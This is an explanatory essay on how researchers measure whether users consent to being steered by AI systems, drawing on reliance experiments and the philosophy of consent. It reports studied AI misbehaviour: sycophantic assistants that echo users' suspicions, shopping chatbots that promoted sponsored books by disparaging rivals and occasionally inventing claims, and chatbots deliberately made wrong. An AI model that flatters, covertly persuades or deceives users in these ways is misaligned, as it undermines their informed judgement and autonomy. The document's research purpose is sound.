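# Measuring how far users consent to being steered by persuasive AI systems

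## What consent to AI influence means and why it is hard to measure

Consent to AI influence is a person's agreement to let an AI system shape what they think or do, whether through a chatbot's advice, an assistant's praise or a feed's choice of the next video. Research on the subject draws on experiments with people who use automated advice and on the work of moral philosophers, who have long asked when agreement counts as valid consent. The question matters in practice because companies tune these systems partly on what users click, rate and come back to, as if those acts were consent.

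Steering is any influence by an AI system that moves a user's beliefs, choices or habits in a particular direction. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, counts it as influence when a person does, believes or feels something they otherwise would not have. Consent to steering is a user's informed, voluntary and competent acceptance of a particular influence. Merely going along with the influence is compliance, which does not by itself establish consent. The difference between compliance and consent is hard to see from outside, as three ordinary cases show.

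Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and a chatbot tells a user that the ball costs 10 cents. The user could find the mistake with a few seconds of addition, since the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, but writes the answer down anyway. This puzzle is the best-known item on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people an adapted version of the test and an optional chatbot, which hidden instructions made wrong on some questions. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, which is called over-reliance. They rejected its right answers 7.3% of the time, which is called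 under-reliance. Their override rate, the share of wrong answers they rejected, was 20.2%.

In another case, a person who has begun to suspect a partner of being manipulative describes a quarrel to a chatbot and asks "is this manipulation?" The chatbot agrees and gives reasons. The same question recurs in the conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Who's in Charge?* Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers can produce it on purpose. For example, the instructions for the most extreme assistant in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) include "Never say the user is wrong". But researchers measure different things under the name of sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that measure agreement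 with false facts, approval of the user's conduct in a quarrel, support for the user's politics, and failure to question how the user framed the problem.

The last case involves no conversation. A person opens a video feed at nine, means to stop at ten, and is still scrolling at ten thirty. The feed runs on an engagement loop, in which a recommender learns from what holds attention and then shows more of it. The system treats every extra minute as evidence of interest. Economists use the term revealed preference for what a person's choices suggest they want, as opposed to what they say they want. In this case, the extra half hour suggests that the person wanted to keep watching, even though they had planned to stop at ten.

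### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Persuasion is influence aimed at changing a belief or action, whether by reasons or by other means. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) adds that it is intentional, leaves the person free to refuse, and usually works through language. By that definition, the video feed may steer without persuading, because it can keep this particular person awake without anyone intending it. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) observes that it often works covertly, by hiding the influencer's purpose or exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) classes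 it as a special case of manipulation. Coercion forcibly narrows the options, while nudging keeps them all and changes how they appear.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles, a fifth of which were randomly marked as sponsored. When a shopping chatbot simply showed sponsored books first, which is a nudge, 26.8% of readers chose one, compared with 22.4% on an ordinary search page with the same ordering. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

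When the researchers then told the models to promote the sponsored titles, the figure rose to 61.2%. Some of what the models wrote was plain enthusiasm or an argument that the book suited the reader. But they also attached caveats and warnings to rival books far more often than to sponsored ones, and described the rivals in perfunctory terms. Occasionally they made things up, which is deception. The study involved no coercion, which would have meant refusing to provide any book except a sponsored one.

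Whether the faint praise of rival books counts as manipulation is debatable, since human booksellers do it too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. They describe manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. Anyone who adopts that definition has to establish consent before ruling out manipulation, so citing the absence of manipulation as proof of consent would be circular.

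### Able to resist, resisting, accepting

Whether a user was able to resist the influence, whether they did resist it, and whether they accepted it are three separate questions. People confuse them when they say that someone "could have just checked" or "chose to keep watching".

It is hard to tell whether a user could have resisted a wrong answer, even on the bat-and-ball puzzle. Shaw and Nave's participants who had no chatbot got only 45.8% of the questions right, and a person who copies a wrong answer to a puzzle they would have missed anyway had little ability to resist it. Unused resistance is the gap between the influence a user could have resisted and the influence they did resist. To estimate it, a researcher has to give people a reason to try harder and measure what changes. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them at once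 whether they had got it right. The override rate was 42.3% in that group and 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. The difference of 22.3 percentage points is only a rough estimate of the second group's unused resistance, because the feedback also taught people that the chatbot made mistakes, which raised their ability along with their effort.

Warnings raise the same difficulty. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in attitudes by 48.1%. A few sentences, without any training, were enough for people to resist about half of the influence, but those sentences gave them information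 that the unwarned group lacked. A smaller shift is also not the same as better judgement, because the topics had reasonable arguments on both sides and some warned participants may have discounted a good one.

Whether users accept an influence is separate from whether they could have resisted it. A traveller who takes a chatbot's first restaurant suggestion could easily have looked further but is content not to have. The person scrolling at half past ten may have been just as able to stop, but did not want to keep scrolling. The person with the suspicion is a harder case, because they accept the influence wholeheartedly and may have been almost unable to resist it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user who reasons flawlessly. Let *h*\* be the user's hypothesis and *d* a piece of evidence. The sycophantic assistant picks its examples from *p*(*d* | *h*\*),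 the evidence expected if the hypothesis were true, but the user needs examples from *p*(*d* | true process), the evidence the world actually produces. The user treats each example as new evidence from the world and grows more certain, although the examples would have looked the same had the hypothesis been false. Careful thinking does not help, because the fault lies in how the assistant chose the evidence. Such a user accepts the influence willingly but without the information that consent requires.

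### Five signals that studies treat as consent

No instrument reads acceptance directly, so researchers and companies rely on stand-ins. Five are common.

1. Permission given beforehand: the user agrees to terms, reads a notice or switches a feature on. It comes at the right time, but it covers only what the user could foresee.
2. Continued use: the user comes back, or does not leave. This is revealed preference in its simplest form, and the engagement loop runs on it.
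3. Approval ratings: a thumbs-up, or a score for quality or satisfaction. The influence has often done its work by the time the user gives one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones.
4. Stated preference: what people say they want when someone asks. Bengio and colleagues contrast what users want in the moment, such as more engagement, with what they say they want after time to reflect, such as a more fulfilling life.
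5. Endorsement after the fact: the user looks back and approves. When the user has also learned how the influence worked and what it led to, this is reflective endorsement. It is the best informed of the five and comes too late to authorise anything.

The e-book experiment shows how much these measures of consent can differ. In one version, Salvi and colleagues told readers at the start that the chatbot would promote certain books, and marked each one with a "Sponsored" label. The readers went ahead, and 55.5% chose a sponsored book, a rate the researchers could not distinguish statistically from the 61.2% without disclosure. Judged by permission, these readers seem to have consented. Approval ratings also suggest consent, since readers who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page. Their stated views offer less support, because they were no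 more confident than search-page users that the book suited them, and no more likely to say they would read it in the coming month.

Readers could then keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no reliable difference between the versions, and Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the chatbot produced genuine conviction. That interpretation seems generous, because roughly two-thirds of readers gave up their book for a dollar whichever version they saw. The test therefore provides little evidence of how firmly the persuaded readers held to their choice.

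Finally, the researchers explained the whole experiment, pointed out the sponsored books and offered the dollar again. Among readers who had seen the warning and the labels, the share keeping their book fell by 5.0 percentage points, a net loss of perhaps one keeper in seven. Most keepers stood by their choice, which is some evidence of consent. But the fall was almost identical among readers who had never had a warning. If the labels had told people what they needed to know, the explanation should have surprised them less. The researchers suspect that readers noticed the label but didn't recognise the chatbot's arguments as a sales pitch. If so, they had consented to something milder than what happened.

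The shopping task lasted one session, so it can't tell us about continued use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot's settings ranged from cold and formal to warm and companionable. Over the month, 23.0% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and the sessions were part of the study, so this is evidence about the pull to return, not about whether people do return. Still, a company that judged satisfaction only by counting visits would count these people as satisfied.

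### What a persuasion score leaves out

Most evaluations of AI influence collect none of the five signals. Gausen sorts the methods into five families: tests of whether a model refuses to influence people, automated conversations with simulated users, attacks by expert testers, analysis of chat logs, and randomised trials with human participants. The most common are the refusal tests and the simulated conversations, which involve no human user. They are cheap enough to run regularly and show what a model will attempt, but they can't show how a particular person would react to it.

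Trials with people usually follow one pattern, according to Bengio and colleagues. Participants state how far they agree with a claim, read AI-written text or talk to a chatbot, and then state their agreement again. Researchers measure the change, ideally comparing it with the change among people who had no such exposure. Suppose two people both move from 40 to 55 on a 100-point scale. One found the argument good and would still say so tomorrow, while the other felt outmatched and gave in. Each adds 15 points to the total. The score is useful to a developer who wants to know how strong a model's influence is, but it doesn't show why a person's answer changed. Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind acknowledge this in a footnote, where they call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because persuasive and manipulative cues may both have contributed to the change.

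Consent is an individual matter, but Salvi and colleagues' experiment measures a difference between groups. About 20% of readers would have chosen a sponsored book by chance, so many of the 61.2% who chose one were never steered, and the data don't show which ones. An extra question about whether readers noticed any bias helps a little. Only 22.3% in that version said they had, so most of those the chatbot did steer were probably unaware of it, and their choice can hardly count as informed acceptance.

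A trial with a proper comparison group measures the system's causal responsibility, meaning how much it changed the outcome, whether or not it deserves blame. The trial does not establish comparative fault, the legal practice of dividing fault for a harm among several parties by percentage, because the shift in attitude needed both a chatbot that argued and a user who did not discount the argument. Orchinik and Rand's 48.1% is the size of a warning's effect, the share of the chatbot's influence that the warning removed. If that made the unwarned user responsible for about half of the influence, the same reasoning would make the chatbot responsible for all of it, since removing the chatbot would have removed all of the influence, and the two shares would add up to about 150%.

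## When going along with influence counts as consent

Doctors and medical researchers have had to think harder than most about consent, because much of what they do to people would be assault without it. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) list the five elements of consent that most writers in law and medicine accept: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the act of consenting. They doubt that the list amounts to a definition. A physician who needs an operation may already understand it without any disclosure, so disclosure matters mainly as a means to understanding.

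Faden and Beauchamp define informed consent as intentionally authorising someone to do a particular thing, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control. Any autonomous act involves understanding, intention and freedom from control. Authorisation makes such an act consent, and Faden and Beauchamp distinguish it sharply from assent. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal goes along with it without permitting it, and patients often go along with doctors in the same way. Someone who authorises an act uses their own authority to give another party the right to do it, and takes on some responsibility for the result.

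Competence is the ability to make the particular decision at hand, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*. An adult can be competent to choose a film but, during a week of jealousy, not competent to weigh evidence about a partner. Consent also has a scope. The same encyclopedia's *Informed Consent* explains that people consent to an act under a certain description. A man who lets a physician examine him for cancer has agreed to a medical examination, but he has not agreed to the same touching for some other purpose.

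The law often requires less than real authorisation. Faden and Beauchamp use "effective consent" for consent that satisfies an institution's rules, and they show how much the two can differ. In their example, a well-informed nineteen-year-old gives a kidney to her twin in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Software usually produces the opposite mismatch, because a click on "I agree" can satisfy the rules even when the user has read nothing and authorised very little.

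### The three cases against the conditions

The person who copies the chatbot's answer of 10 cents comes closest to consent. The chatbot was optional, nobody applied any pressure, and an adult who can add is competent to decide whether to work out the answer themselves. The case for consent is weakest on information, because the user may know that chatbots make mistakes but does not know that this answer is one. The user authorised something like "work this out for me". A patient who says "operate on me" accepts the ordinary risks of competent surgery, and for Faden and Beauchamp, the person who authorises an act takes on responsibility for it only if the other party acts responsibly. By the same reasoning, the user consented to relying on the chatbot with its normal rate of error. That consent would not cover Shaw and Nave's hidden instructions, which made the chatbot wrong on purpose.

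The person who asks "is this manipulation?" wants the answer and is glad to get it, but has not validly consented to the influence. They asked for a judgement about their partner, and a sycophantic assistant instead gives them their own suspicion back with reasons attached, which is outside the scope of what they agreed to. They also lack the information to consent, because they cannot see that the assistant would have done the same for the opposite suspicion. Their competence to consent is doubtful too. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), an article on the ethics of chatbots that speak in a caring, human-like way, lists requests to confirm a suspicion among the signs that a conversation may distort someone's beliefs.

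At nine o'clock, the person with the video feed met every condition for consenting to about an hour of videos. At ten they are still watching. Nobody forces them to stay, and they know the app picks videos to keep them watching, but it is hard to find an act by which they authorised another half hour. Silence can express consent where a convention gives it that meaning, as when a patient does not protest at a nurse approaching with a syringe, but no such convention makes failing to close an app a form of permission. People do sometimes revise their plans by staying, but the number of minutes watched doesn't show whether they did.

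The conditions apply more strictly when more is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody asks each citizen to consent to health advertisements or new traffic rules, and that the need for robust consent grows as an intervention becomes riskier, more private and more closely tied to a person's values. It also grows when the practitioner is unsupervised or has a conflict of interest. An AI system therefore needs very little consent to suggest a restaurant but much more to judge someone's relationship, particularly if its maker profits when the user comes back.

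### An adult who could have checked or left

There is a respectable argument for saying "you could have just checked." Suppose a physician explains a treatment simply and fairly, and a patient who could easily have followed the explanation signs the form without listening. Some philosophers hold that this consent is valid. They draw on T. M. Scanlon's idea that what often matters is whether a person had the opportunity to choose well, however well they chose. Bromwich and Millum (2013) similarly argue that consent can be valid even when the person has not understood everything the other party ought to disclose.

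The same reasoning applies easily to AI systems. If a chatbot carries a clear warning, its answers are easy to check, and the user is a capable adult, it is condescending to treat the user's reliance as something that merely happened to them. It would also mean that nobody could rely on another person's agreement, since anyone could cancel it later by claiming inattention. A person may even know that they understand something poorly and still sensibly decide to go ahead, as most people do with medicines.

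But the careless patient signed a form. The argument shows that a poorly informed yes can still count as a yes, so it applies only where the person gave one. The user who typed the puzzle into the chatbot gave a kind of yes by making the request. The argument doesn't cover the person still scrolling at half past ten, who has made no request since nine.

The argument also assumes that the other party has behaved well. A physician who notices that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should make some effort to explain it again, even if the first explanation was excellent. A company is in the same position if its own data show that users mistake flattery for independent judgement. Someone who holds the opportunity view can accept both limits and still apply it to many cases in which users deliberately delegate to a system whose makers have dealt fairly with them. Even then, users have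 to know roughly what they are delegating. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* treats this knowledge as a requirement separate from competence and voluntariness.

Showing that a user could have checked often establishes negligence rather than consent. Negligence is a failure to take care that a person ought to have taken. A cyclist who leaves a bicycle unlocked outside a station has been careless with it, but has not given it to the thief. Consent is an act that requires some idea of what is being permitted, whereas negligence is an omission, usually by someone who doesn't know what they would have to know in order to consent. Carelessness also doesn't remove the person's complaint against the other party, as consent would, though a court may reduce what they can recover.

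A person is negligent only if they had a duty to do better as well as the ability, and measuring unused resistance shows only the ability. For example, a nurse who copies a drug dose from a chatbot without checking it and a volunteer who copies an answer to a puzzle may have had the same unused resistance, but only the nurse had a duty to protect a patient.

### Influence that works only while nobody notices it

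*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weak points in how they decide. This definition suggests that nobody can consent to such influence while it is happening. To authorise an influence, a person has to have it in mind, and an influence that works only because they don't would then stop working. Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), similarly describes manipulation as a chain of events that succeeds "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Sycophancy works this way, since an assistant's agreement reassures people as long as they take it for an independent opinion.

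Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that a lot of manipulation happens in the open. Klenk imagines Marianne, a moderate Republican who knows that Twitter favours posts that stir people up and that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. Using the site still makes her angrier at the media and the left. In another example, a woman approaching thirty sees more and more advertisements for baby products, recognises exactly what the marketers are doing, and still starts to doubt her decision not to have children. Nagging and guilt trips are just as visible to their targets. These people all know how they are being influenced, but it would be odd to say that Marianne has consented to her anger.

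The argument may also apply too widely. People dress up for job interviews, and health campaigns use frightening pictures of diseased lungs, to appeal to feelings more than reasoning. If people could not consent to such influence, ordinary social life would be full of violations.

A defender of the argument can reply by limiting it to influence that depends on the target's ignorance and explaining the open cases differently. Robert Noggle's work offers one explanation. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) starts with a broad description of manipulation as a means of getting people to do what they were not at first inclined to do. Noggle's more recent account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure induces akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement.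 The flattered user has a faulty belief and so lacks the information to consent. The person at half past ten has the information but disagrees with what they are doing, which is hardly authorisation either. Akrasia describes this late-night scroller well, though critics may well doubt that pressure always works through it.

Klenk defines manipulation by the influencer's conduct. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. A feed that ranks videos by expected watching time fits this definition closely, because the ranking would be the same whether or not a video gave the viewer any reason to stay up. A researcher could establish this from the design without observing any users. Software may not have aims, but one could trace the carelessness to the people who built it. Klenk explicitly limits the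 definition to manipulative action and leaves open what it is to be manipulated. The definition also leaves open whether the action is wrong, since parents often treat small children this way. Finding that a system manipulates in Klenk's sense therefore doesn't establish whether the user consented, which needs separate evidence.

Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view amounts to blaming victims. If manipulation exists only while the target fails to notice it, a target who could have noticed it could have prevented it, and seems to have had a duty to do so. Klenk finds it unacceptable that being manipulated could involve a moral failing. Distinguishing negligence from consent weakens this objection, because a careless person can still be wronged. It is harder to dismiss Klenk's practical warning that a policy built on awareness will tend towards educating the public, which is politically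 easier than regulating the companies.

#### Would it still work if disclosed?

If dependence on secrecy rules out consent, we can apply a publicity test, which asks whether an influence would survive disclosure. The puzzle-solver would no longer be influenced after learning that the answer is wrong. The assistant's agreement should lose most of its weight for the person with the suspicion once they learn that it would have backed the opposite suspicion just as readily. Telling the person with the feed that the app chooses videos to keep them up would probably change nothing, because they already knew. The feed therefore passes the test, which is surprising because its user is the only one of the three who had planned to stop. Passing shows that an influence does not need secrecy, but the user may still not have accepted it.

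Failing the test counts for more, but it isn't conclusive. A magician's misdirection stops working once someone explains it, yet the audience agreed to it by buying tickets. The result also applies only to the particular disclosure tested. "This chatbot promotes certain books" and "that lukewarm sentence was meant to put you off the other book" are both true of the chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment, but a sales pitch might still work after the first disclosure and not after the second.

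### Agreeing in advance to be manipulated

The conjurer's audience consented before the trick began, and users of AI systems can also consent in advance. Someone learning Spanish switches on reminders that they know will make them feel guilty, because they expect to lose the will to study by bedtime. A shopper who is curious about a sales chatbot asks it to sell as hard as it can. If the argument about hidden influence is right, neither person can consent to the influence as it takes effect, but the argument doesn't rule out consent given beforehand.

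Medicine has comparable cases. Patients sign directives that bind their later selves, and some ask a physician to lie to them if the prognosis is hopeless. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously hand every medical decision to the physician. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists usually disapprove of such blanket permission and are more comfortable with waivers the patient can cancel at any time.

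The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation has an example closer to the habit app. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution. Many people would think Irving was justified, but would still prefer that he had found an honest way. Tonya never asked him to do this. If she had told him beforehand, "say whatever it takes to stop me going back", much of the remaining unease would go away, but not all of it, because "whatever it takes" has limits that she didn't spell out, and she probably didn't mean that Irving could falsely tell her that her mother was dying.

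Scope therefore matters most in advance consent. The learner needs to know the kind of influence and its purpose, but not each instance. If the app starts using the same guilt-inducing reminders to bring people back for advertisements, the learner's permission no longer covers them. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes a similar limit in European law, under which software that accepts an offer on a user's behalf generally binds the user only within the authority the user granted. For this reason, signing up for a video service is a weak form of advance consent. New users agree to recommendations, but it would be strange to say they also agree to be kept watching past the time they meant to stop.

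A person who asks an app to block videos after 10 p.m. may want to cancel the block at 10:05, just when it is meant to work. Obeying would defeat the purpose of the original request, but refusing would leave the person under the control of software they have just told to stop. Some rights to withdraw may be impossible to sign away, such as the right to leave a clinical trial. Delaying the cancellation until the next morning is a reasonable compromise for a video block, but not for anything that could do serious harm overnight.

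### What the person would endorse on reflection

A user who keeps scrolling is free to stop, but the desire to continue may not really be theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* makes a similar distinction between freedom, which concerns the ability to act, and autonomy, which concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires behind the act.

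The best-known account of that authenticity comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who compared three drug addicts. As Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains, the unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes he did not act on his craving. The willing addict is content to have the craving and would try to get it back if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about the craving. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. In a 1971 passage quoted on a Pomona College course page, he wrote that people exercise freedom of the will by bringing their will into line with these volitions. Three people scrolling at half past ten might differ in the same way even if their viewing records were identical.

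Dworkin (1981) argues in *The Concept of Autonomy* that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that move them and make those influences their own, through a process that meets certain procedural conditions. This suggests a standard for consent to steering: a person accepts an influence if they would still want to be moved by it after understanding how it worked. The standard explains why a traveller who takes the first restaurant suggestion has no complaint, and why the same person can welcome the language app's tricks but resent the video feed for using the same ones.

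One long-standing objection is that the account leads to an infinite regress. If a desire needs the endorsement of a higher desire, the higher desire needs endorsement too. *Disputing Autonomy (2008)* distinguishes two answers. Frankfurt and others appeal to the structure of a person's desires, while Dworkin and others appeal to the procedure by which the person came to endorse them.

A different objection, more pressing for AI systems that adapt to their users, is that the influence can itself produce the user's endorsement of it. An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to a person's circumstances, so that they come to want what they already have. For example, someone might spend every evening with an assistant that never disagrees and, after some months, find friends who argue back tiring. If a researcher then explained how sycophancy works and what it had done to those friendships,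 the user might calmly and sincerely reply that they prefer things this way. The user would be endorsing the influence on reflection, but the influence would have produced that endorsement. According to Xu and colleagues, such a person is unlikely to notice a problem because people who are becoming dependent typically feel that things are going well.

Dworkin's procedural conditions are meant to exclude this. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes the requirement that identification not come about through influences that make it "in some way alien to the individual", and argues that even a person who meets it may not be autonomous. Dworkin later stopped requiring that people identify with their desires, and required instead that they be able to ask whether they do. This standard is easier to meet, so it helps less against adaptive preferences, because a contented user can ask the question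 and answer yes. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that tests of reflection face a general problem, since undemanding ones let in clear counterexamples and demanding ones exclude people whom everyone regards as autonomous.

A researcher can reduce the difficulty by asking people for their view before they start using a system, during use, and again after some weeks without it. An endorsement that appears only during use is suspect. But the earlier view shouldn't automatically take precedence. People who learn an instrument come to value things that meant nothing to them before, and we don't usually consider that corruption. Comparing the answers would show that a preference changed, but the researcher would still have to find out whether it changed because the person discovered something or because their alternatives had dwindled.

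Even a perfect test of what users would endorse would show only whether an influence fits their values, not whether they gave permission for it. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, however reliably an algorithm predicts that the patient will be glad afterwards. For minor steering, where asking permission each time would be absurd, fit with the user's values may be the best standard available. It is a poor substitute for permission when the stakes are high and the system could have asked.

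#### Firm or satisfied agreement

Xu and colleagues take the worry about contented users further. They argue that a person under coercion may state a decision firmly, and a person who has gradually handed their judgement to a chatbot may be entirely satisfied, so both will appear to consent. They conclude that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy, and one of their proposed rules is never to treat agreement as authorisation. This rule applies Faden and Beauchamp's distinction between assent and authorisation to a setting in which the system itself may have produced the assent.

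As stated, the conclusion is too strong. Satisfaction can be evidence of autonomy without being proof of it. How much evidence it provides depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{autonomous})}{P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{not autonomous})}$$

If autonomous users are satisfied twice as often as the others, learning that someone is satisfied doubles the odds that they are autonomous. If both groups are satisfied equally often, it doesn't change the odds. Xu and colleagues give good reasons to expect nearly equal rates among people who have slowly become dependent, but their article is conceptual and contains no measurements. With flattery, autonomous users could even be satisfied less often than the others, because people in the 2025 sycophancy study rated the flattering replies higher.

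The same article asks designers to treat a user's description of their situation as evidence, not as a symptom. That is hard to reconcile with giving the user's agreement no weight, and without this requirement any researcher could overrule any contented user. The more defensible reading is that agreement does not settle whether the user consented, which also depends on how they reached the decision. Xu and colleagues would ask whether the user had real alternatives, whether the reasons were the user's own and whether the user could have disagreed.

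## Experiments on following wrong AI advice

How people reach a decision is easiest to study when the question has a right answer. If someone accepts advice that is demonstrably wrong, the researcher at least knows that good evidence did not compel them to accept it. Experiments on reliance therefore use tasks such as puzzles, diagnoses and price estimates. In 20 of the 22 such experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, the participant answers alone, sees the AI system's advice, and then gives a final answer. The first answer records what each person thought before the advice could influence them.

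### Four outcomes and two rates

When either a person's first answer or the AI's advice is right, but not both, the final answer shows which one the person followed. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a classification of the possible outcomes that later researchers have widely adopted.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
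| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |

Over-reliance has a narrower meaning here than usual, because the person must have had the right answer and given it up. Researchers compute two rates from the table:

$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

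$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

Suppose a trainee reads 100 X-rays for fractures. On 20, her first reading is right and the software is wrong. She keeps her reading on 12 of these, so her relative self-reliance is 0.6. On another 30, her first reading is wrong and the software is right. She switches on 24 of these, so her relative AI reliance is 0.8. She and the software agree on the remaining 50, which count toward neither rate.

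Relative self-reliance is a stricter measure than the override rate. The override rate counts every piece of wrong advice that a user rejects, even if the user then gives a different wrong answer. Relative self-reliance covers only people whose first answer was right, so it is more direct evidence of whether people could have resisted wrong advice that they followed. It is still imperfect, because some right first answers are lucky guesses, and a person who drops a guess has not given up much.

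Each rate can mislead when read without the other. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, had 46 people in the UK diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants worked with two AI models in turn, and half of the advice they saw from each was wrong. One model had been trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases, so that its errors leaned towards dengue. With the evenly trained model, relative self-reliance averaged 0.58 and relative AI reliance 0.55. With the dengue-heavy model, relative self-reliance rose to 0.75, which alone would suggest stronger resistance to wrong advice, but relative AI reliance fell to 0.12. Participants had apparently noticed a problem with the model and largely stopped following its advice, even when it would have corrected a mistake.

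Neither relative AI reliance nor relative self-reliance measures whether a person accepts being steered. Someone who follows all advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, whether they sensibly decided to defer to the AI or never thought of disagreeing with it.

#### When the first answer and the advice agree

If the trainee sees a fracture, the software reports one and her final answer is a fracture, nobody can tell whether she relied on the software. She might have ignored it, or it might have stopped her from taking a second look that would have changed her mind. Von Felten and colleagues therefore exclude such cases.

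Many studies don't take into account what people thought before they saw the AI's advice. Ten of the experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis count a person as over-relying whenever the advice and the final answer are both wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared professional tutors with lay people on decisions about tutoring, defined over-reliance as being wrong on a question where the AI's suggestion was wrong. By that definition, even the control participants, who never saw a suggestion, had an over-reliance rate. Their rate was lower than that of the people who saw wrong suggestions, and only this difference is evidence of influence.

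The same experiment suggests that skill at a task and the ability to resist wrong advice are separate. Without AI suggestions, the tutors and the lay people did not differ significantly. When they saw only a wrong label from the AI, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the lay people 75.5%.

#### Weight of advice

Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moved towards the advice:

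$$\text{Weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who guesses that a flat rents for €800, sees an AI estimate of €1,000 and settles on €950 has moved €150 out of a possible €200, a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. If the first estimate already equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so the problem of agreement arises here too. The appendix of Raees and Papangelis prints the fraction for this weight upside down.

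An average weight of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the people adopted it and the rest ignored it. The difference matters for a study of consent, because people who moved halfway probably compared the two estimates, while people who copied the advice may not have. The formula also doesn't account for whether the advice was good.

### The cognitive surrender experiments

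For the sake of realism, Shaw and Nave did not collect a first answer from participants before giving them access to AI. Participants could open a working chatbot beside each puzzle and ask it anything, or leave it closed. Shaw defended this design in an interview with Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, arguing that showing people a ready-made AI answer is not the same as letting them decide whether, when and how to ask for one. Because the design doesn't reveal what a given participant would have answered alone, the experiments can establish influence only by comparing groups.

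In three experiments, 1,372 people each got seven puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball, and they gave 9,593 answers in total. The researchers let the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, behave normally except on the puzzle at hand. For that puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot, which they opened on slightly more than half of the puzzles. The people working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports this as a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 15, although the unrounded loss is 14.3.

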